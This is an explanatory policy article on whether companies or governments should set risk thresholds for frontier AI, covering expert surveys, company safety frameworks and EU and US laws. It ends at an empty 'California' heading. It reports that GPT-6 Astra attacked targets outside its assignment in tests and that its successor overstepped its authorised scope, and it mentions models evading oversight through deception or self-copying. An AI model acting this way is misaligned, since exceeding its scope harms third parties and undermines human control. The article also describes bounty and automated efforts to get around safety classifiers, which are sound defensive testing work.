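# Who should set the risk thresholds for frontier AI: companies or governments?

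## What is a risk threshold, and who promised to set one?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what the technology can do, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and governments fear that such a model could carry out cyberattacks, act outside human control or help someone build a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which a developer may not build or release a model without further safeguards. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm together with its severity. The companies that build frontier models set most of the thresholds that determine whether those models are built or released, and publish them in policies known as safety frameworks.

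People disagree about whether governments should set the thresholds instead of companies. Those who favour companies say that they know their own models and can revise a rule quickly. Those who favour governments answer that the public bears the danger, and that a company has a financial interest in where it sets its own limit. The answer affects several practical questions: whether a company that meets an official threshold should escape liability, what a government may do about a model that breaks no published rule, and how outsiders can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

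Few specialists want companies or governments to set the thresholds alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024 and scored their answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Thresholds set solely by companies scored −1.43, the lowest mark in the survey. Thresholds set solely by governments scored −0.42, and panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people, scored 1.08. The respondents came from the OECD's expert network and leading research institutions, so the results are little evidence of what the public thinks.

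### The kinds of threshold

Aviation has a clear example of a risk threshold. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, the US Federal Aviation Administration wants the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. This threshold specifies a severity (the aircraft cannot land safely), a probability (one in a billion), and a unit of exposure (an hour of flight). Without the probability, an engineer could not tell whether a design passes.

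Regulators can also set two thresholds. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, while a risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable and needs no further work. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which engineers call reducing it to "as low as reasonably practicable". The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed liked this arrangement for AI and disliked the idea of a single threshold covering every kind of harm.

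A capability threshold describes something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. That description does not specify how many people would follow the instructions or how many of them would succeed. Some practitioners use the term for the ability alone, while Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as an ability together with the safeguards that would make it tolerable, and use "red line" for an ability that no safeguard could make tolerable.

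A compute threshold, which is cruder still, sets an amount of training computation above which a law or policy applies to a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to pick out general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check how much computation a model used, and the developer knows the amount before training starts. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, while some very large models have only harmless abilities. It suggests using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and the surveyed experts broadly agreed.

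Harm definitions cause the most confusion, because they can look like risk thresholds. A law may cover incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These numbers specify only how severe the outcome must be. A model with a one in ten chance of contributing to 50 deaths and a model with a one in ten billion chance both fall under the same definition, and almost any powerful general tool has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths. To turn the definition into a risk threshold, a lawmaker would have to add a maximum probability for that outcome over a set period.

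Meta's framework of February 2025 falls between these categories. The Frontier Model Forum describes Meta's approach as outcome-based. The company lists outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios in which a model could cause them, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This test of causation partly serves the purpose that a probability serves in aviation.

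The kinds of threshold are also easy to confuse because people use one as a stand-in for another. Capability thresholds have become the most common type in company frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a developer can test an ability today, whereas estimating risk requires data on past incidents, and hardly any exists. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but independent experts largely share the premise. In the survey, the statement that a lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate scored 1.23. Relying on capability thresholds obscures the tolerance for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that capability tests can encode that tolerance implicitly. A company that treats one ability as alarming and a slightly lesser one as harmless has judged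 how likely disaster is in each case, even if nobody wrote the judgment down.

### From a tolerated risk to a decision

In a 2024 paper, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a method for bringing that view into the open. Participants in the OECD's public consultation, which Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, recommended the paper more often than any other. Someone first sets a risk threshold by deciding how likely a given harm may be. The developer then models how the harm would come about and works backwards to find the ability at which the risk would pass that threshold. That ability becomes the capability threshold. The developer tests its AI model for the ability and, if the model has it, adds safeguards or holds the model back. The risk threshold therefore shapes this decision indirectly, through the capability threshold.

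A developer could also apply the threshold directly, by estimating the finished model's risk and comparing it with the threshold. Koessler and her co-authors would rely more on this method only as the estimates improve. The surveyed experts were similarly wary. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but a strict rule against releasing any model above the threshold scored 0.00.

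An example makes the working-backwards step concrete. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose a society will tolerate, from one new model, an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose too that 50 people a year attempt such an attack, and that without the model each attempt has a 1 in a million chance of success. When the chances are this small, the yearly risk is very nearly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance per attempt. So:

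allowed rise per attempt = (1 in 10,000) ÷ 50 = 2 in a million

Each attempt's chance of success may rise from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. The capability threshold would then be something like "the model makes a would-be attacker three times as likely to succeed". Evaluators could test for this with a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. They would have to use a safe substitute for the real task, and someone would have to judge how far success at the substitute carries over to an actual attack.

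If 500 people a year make the attempt instead, the same tolerated risk divided by 500 allows a rise of only 0.2 in a million per attempt, or 20 per cent. A model that doubles an attacker's chances would pass under the first estimate and fail under this one, although society's attitude to risk has not changed. A 20 per cent effect is also much harder to detect in a small study than a tripling.

The model might also affect the number of attempts. If it led another 50 people to try, there would be 100 attempts instead of 50. The yearly risk was 50 in a million before the model, and the society has agreed to add 100 in a million. Spread over 100 attempts, the total of 150 in a million allows each attempt a 1.5 in a million chance of success. The permitted rise in each attempt's chance of success would then be 50 per cent instead of 200 per cent.

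The number of attempts, the baseline chance of success and the help the model gives are matters of fact, even if they are poorly known. An expert on terrorism or biology could show that the figure of 50 is wrong, but not that 1 in 10,000 is wrong, because that is a judgment about how much danger people should have to live with in return for the model's benefits. Counting only *added* danger, usually called marginal risk, and granting the allowance to each model separately are judgments too. Ten models that each used up the full allowance would together add a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year.

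Schuett and colleagues asked about four sources that other industries have used and that the 1 in 10,000 figure could come from. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds borrowed from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) all drew mild support. Revealed preference, which infers an acceptable level from the risks people already take in everyday activities such as driving, scored −0.02. None of the four appears to have consensus support, and the argument about companies and governments concerns this figure far more than the biology.

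### The promises made in Seoul

Before anyone promised to set thresholds, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed "pre-specifying risk thresholds" among good practices for companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies and governments made separate promises to set them.

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine are based in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The others include Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. The text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company must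 also check whether a model has breached a threshold and how close it has come. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The commitments give governments a loosely defined role. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate". They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should publish how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, and share the withheld detail with trusted actors, again as appropriate. They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks and the companies' frameworks. The signatories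 never settled who decides what is appropriate, so in practice each company does.

They also did not settle on a kind of threshold. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A company can therefore meet the terms of its promise without stating a probability.

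Governments made their promise a day later, when ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models would be severe without appropriate mitigations, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, but they set no level for either ability.

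Officials presented the statement as stronger than its wording warrants. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the same release, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would together set thresholds "where risks become severe".

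The difference between those two phrases matters because a severe risk is one grave enough to need safeguards, while an intolerable risk is one that nobody should take. Governments could have delivered everything they announced in Seoul and still have left each company to decide how much danger is too much. Raman and colleagues read the two pledges as covering the same thresholds, and took the governments' version as a sign that they wanted to challenge the limits industry sets for itself. Some ministers may have wanted to, but the text they signed commits them to less.

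### What became of the governments' promise

As the French summit approached, campaigners treated the promise as still in force. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged participants to begin work on standard international thresholds and to have each country commit to helping develop them. The think tank modelled this on civil nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where international bodies define risk thresholds and countries then adopt them through national rules or treaties.

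The summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift in emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI. In the final declaration of the AI Action Summit (2025), 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission praised the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They set no threshold and did not mention the proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready by then. China signed, but the United States, home to most of the Seoul companies, and the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, did not. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence institute RUSI, complains that the organisers scheduled no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks.

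A discussion at the Seoul summit came closest to the work announced there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, and the OECD's AI unit brought together people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office, civil society and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants doubted that anyone could yet set a numerical threshold for AI like those in aviation, because the systems keep changing, few incidents are on record, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to count. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This seems a fair reply to the point about novelty, but it does less to answer the point about general purpose, since a reactor is built for a single use.

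As in the worked example above, several participants found it hard to translate between a threshold stated as a risk and one stated as an ability, and developers who model risk differently end up with different thresholds. Participants noticed that companies tend to watch the same dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model autonomy) and warned that this agreement might be groupthink. They accepted that any threshold rests on value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. The organisers closed by inviting others to help answer a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, although the government effort was supposed to have produced proposals by that week.

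A year later, in February 2026, the summit series moved to New Delhi, where 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration had no concrete commitments and pointed to voluntary initiatives, so it can't have set an agreed threshold, though it may have mentioned the idea. Companies also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, the first is about gathering evidence on how people use AI in the real world, rather than about intolerable risk.

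The Delhi summit's declaration may have won broad support by including less substance. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the American endorsement that Washington may back voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it opposes formal global AI governance. If so, a binding shared threshold would have to come from somewhere other than a summit declaration. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, argues that the summit's effect will depend on how well it connects with the UN's global dialogue on AI governance and its new AI bodies.

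## How do companies set their own thresholds, and have they kept to them?

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for calling off a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. All twelve explained how they would update their frameworks.

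Most of the frameworks add a second test after the capability threshold. Once a model reaches the threshold and the developer has added safeguards, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or keep training it. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), calls this test an "acceptable training or deployment threshold".

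Companies describe the AI capabilities in their thresholds at some length but say little about how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither gives a figure for the risk that may remain, so the limit depends on how each company interprets "sufficiently" or "appropriately".

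### Biological weapons thresholds at four companies

Biological weapons are the easiest domain to compare, because nearly every framework covers them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026, but the table gives their 2025 wording, as recorded by METR.

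| Company and level | When a model reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | It can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic maintains or improves its "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | It can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Anthropic applies protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advises policymakers on detection and response |
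| OpenAI, High | It gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, towards creating a known threat | OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the engineering of a threat without human intervention when connected to equipment | OpenAI requires safeguards during development too |
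| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (2025) | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google DeepMind applies its most rigorous governance and mitigation |
| Meta, critical (2025) | It would uniquely enable a listed scenario, such as small groups with little skill carrying out complex laboratory work | Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

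Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include access controls, classifiers that screen conversations for weapons content, bounties for people who find ways around the screening, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic abbreviates its two chemical and biological thresholds as CB-1 and CB-2.

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level both describe roughly the same danger, that a model could help a person with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon they could not have made alone. The upper levels differ more. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert create something new, while Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that can replace the expert. Anthropic suggests that there are hundreds of such experts worldwide.

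Reaching CB-2 would not, by itself, oblige Anthropic to stop anything. But Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry with a CB-2 model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, a level meant to resist most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

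The April 2026 revisions mostly made the other two frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added "tracked" capability levels below the critical ones in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes, reports that these levels trigger assessment and mitigation earlier and that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still defines thresholds by catastrophic outcomes, and it adds loss of control to the two domains Meta already covered. Meta also began publishing safety reports on its models, starting with Muse Spark.

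At all four companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months and ask colleagues to criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the scenarios each threshold is based on and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision.

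About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound. Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has also withheld important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. A disputed finding about biological weapons would not by itself require one.

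### The clauses that let a threshold move

A company needs a baseline to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Some baselines are fixed, so a rival's new release cannot change them. OpenAI's High level uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording uses a world without generative AI, and CB-2 uses a world that has only the best models of 2023.

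Whether a model reached Meta's 2025 threshold could depend on what other models were available. Meta classed a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models without either reaching the threshold, since an attacker could use the other company's model instead. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

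The safeguards attached to a threshold may change even if the threshold doesn't. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

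Anthropic has loosened its position in stages. In 2023 it allowed itself to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures. Under the current policy it may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems pose much of the risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation.

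The reasoning behind these clauses has some force. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on a second model may inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone. But Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two models together. Other dangers grow with the number of models or users, regardless of what a terrorist knows. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second could double the chance that some model does. The company must also correctly judge the abilities and safeguards of a competitor's model from outside, when it has trouble measuring those of its own.

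Even if all those judgements are correct, total risk can still climb. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the models on the market together create a 100 in a million chance of catastrophe each year, and that five companies each regard a 10 per cent increase over the current level as too small to matter. The first company relaxes a safeguard, and the risk rises to 110 in a million. The second takes 110 as its baseline and adds 11, which makes 121. After all five have done this the risk is about 161 in a million, and after a second round it is about 259. No single step added more than 10 per cent, but the yearly risk is now more than two and a half times what it was. If the companies had all measured the total against the original 100, the second could not have gone ahead, because its increase would have taken the total past 110.

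Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". A single careless company can speed it up. Its competitors lower their safeguards to just above its level, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival slows this decline, and Anthropic's extra approvals may too. But these conditions apply to companies individually, and none limits the total risk from all of them.

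### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

As far as outsiders can tell, the companies have largely followed their frameworks as written at the time. But they have also rewritten them, sometimes shortly before a threshold mattered.

The biggest change was to Anthropic's promise to pause. Its first policy said the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2024 Anthropic again committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment.

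Anthropic says it gave up the pledge because of a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections continue, the others set the pace and the cautious developer can no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases, both limited to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, the case that most worried Anthropic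 when it made the change. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

Anyone can confirm this change, since Anthropic publishes old and new versions of the policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, included the lost commitment in a list of reasons to doubt the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly decisions as evidence in the company's favor, including a delay to its Mythos model and aggressive filtering of biological content.

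Anthropic has made smaller revisions in the same direction. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that during the first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the threats the standard had to withstand. It said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before it has to meet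 it.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. It had not yet established that the model needed them and was still testing it.

Anthropic has since judged that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, reaches CB-1 but not CB-2, so the policy calls for ASL-3 protections. The company has offered some evidence that these protections are improving. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with the bounty programmes it ran between April and September 2026. The goal, which Anthropic set and assessed itself, was to match or exceed what all the outside participants had found together. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline.

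The CB-2 finding is harder to assess, because Anthropic had recently changed the threshold. Under the May 2025 policy, a model reached the corresponding level if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold again on 26 May, so that a model now has to *substitute* for a rare expert. Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

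Under the 2025 wording, Mythos 5 would have been a much closer case. Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change. A model that speeds up a team of experts may well be less dangerous than one that removes the need to recruit them, but Anthropic itself chose the new test, ran it and announced the result.

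The finding on Opus 5.5 appears to rest on Anthropic's judgement alone. METR has examined the company's risk reporting and, in Mowshowitz's summary, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. This supports Anthropic's broader assessment but does not confirm that Opus 5.5, released in late September, falls short of CB-2, particularly if METR was looking at the August report.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

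OpenAI has faced a harder case in cybersecurity. A model reaches the company's Critical level if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

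The release did not in itself break the framework, which allows OpenAI to deploy a Critical model once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI itself judges whether those restrictions are sufficient.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to a September 2026 report by The Next Web. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. These results make OpenAI's caution look justified, but they show little about how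 well the safeguards on the public version work, because the classifiers were off.

OpenAI then planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That problem does not clearly fall under any of the three dangers OpenAI's framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI seems to have held the model back without a published threshold that required it to, and the public explanation relies on the company's own tests.

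Anthropic did something similar two months later, postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases. Anthropic's safety policy may have contributed to the decision. Eleven days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reported that Anthropic had activated part of that policy.

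These decisions count in the companies' favour, since both accepted delays in a close race. But governments and competitors cannot easily predict when a chief executive will decide to be more careful than the rules require, whereas they can plan around a threshold that a company has published and intends to keep.

### The companies' case

The Frontier Model Forum defends the present arrangement first by pointing to the shortage of past incidents from which to estimate risk. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, whereas much of aviation safety is about preventing unintended failures. The same knowledge of biology that helps someone make a weapon can help someone else develop a drug, so a threshold in the wrong place can itself do harm.

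The Forum sees this as a reason to let developers revise thresholds as they learn. An "if-then" rule (if a model gains this ability, then add these safeguards) lets a company prepare for a danger without paying for protections years too early. The Forum says developers work out the scenarios with outside researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Its argument for revision has some support, since Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in a revision and a statute might have taken years to add them.

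The argument is strongest for capability thresholds, because the developer has the model and the latest test results. The Forum does not extend it to how much risk society should accept. It says that weighing benefits against harms goes beyond technical questions, and that the final decision needs "inclusive public discourse" and governance structures that represent collective values. In the meantime, its members still make that decision each time they release a model.

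Anthropic goes further than the Forum. Its policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to block training, internal use or release when they find the risk unacceptable.

The companies defend their competitor clauses on the grounds that less careful rivals would otherwise gain an advantage. The Forum warns that, for this reason, developers may be unable to sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules. If that is right, a company acting alone cannot promise to keep its threshold fixed, and someone else has to hold its competitors to the same threshold.

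## What thresholds have governments put into law?

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that holds the largest developers accountable for how they manage severe risks. None sets a maximum level of risk for a model. Each law defines the models and harms it covers, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The laws differ most in what officials can do when they think a developer has decided badly.

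New York's governor signed a stricter law in December 2025. It banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but three months later she signed an amendment that removed the ban.

The table below compares the four texts. The American columns are based on the statutes themselves: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. The European column draws partly on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks.

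| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or smaller if the Commission designates them | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, and some smaller models trained from these | Above 10^26 operations |
| Harm definition | Broad, including disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
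| Limit on release | The developer's own acceptance criteria | The developer's own framework | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer's own framework |
| Strongest official response | The Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Court order, and a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

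### The European Union

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk, which is roughly danger large enough to affect the whole EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a detailed way to do this. The Code is optional, and developers may show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

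A developer that signs the Code must identify the systemic risks its model could pose, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the market. The Code also lists risks that every signatory must examine.

The developer writes the acceptance criteria, the tests it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Its framework must describe and justify these criteria, including the "systemic risk tiers" that divide a risk into levels. The developer also outlines the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached. Under the fourth commitment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories then decide "whether or not to proceed" based on their own finding.

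Suppose two developers have equally capable models that can find serious flaws in software. One developer assigns its model to a tier that requires close monitoring of users, while the other chooses a tier that requires nothing extra. Both have described their criteria and given reasons. The Commission's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, might find the second developer's reasons unconvincing, but it could not point to an official tier that the developer had ignored.

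The Code has most of the elements of a risk threshold, but no official has set a maximum probability of harm. When developers are unsure how to interpret the Code's list of risks, they must consider "the probability and severity of harm", following the Act's definition of risk. They must also describe and justify the criteria, but that duty does not by itself require them to state a maximum probability.

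Other duties narrow the developer's choice. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", and once a model is on the market, the developer must reassess the framework at least every 12 months and log how and why it changed anything. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The state-of-the-art rule probably does the most to stop one developer from adopting much laxer criteria than its rivals. It is a weaker check on the industry, because the standard may loosen if every leading developer becomes more tolerant of risk.

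The framework must also state whether governments influence the decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process. A developer can comply by writing that governments have no influence.

The Commission can still overrule a developer. It may request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, officials can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and a developer that refuses faces fines. Under Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request safeguards if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare describes this as a power to require action,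 although the Act uses the word "request".

The only stated condition for a recall is that it be "necessary and appropriate". A developer cannot tell from those words how dangerous a model must be before the Commission acts, so the first contested recall would be the first real evidence of how much risk it tolerates. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for decisions to accumulate.

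Article 93 also lets the Commission hold developers to their promises. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission may make them legally binding. The developer could not then drop them by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Such a binding commitment is the closest thing in current European law to an official threshold for a particular model, though the developer would have proposed it.

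### California

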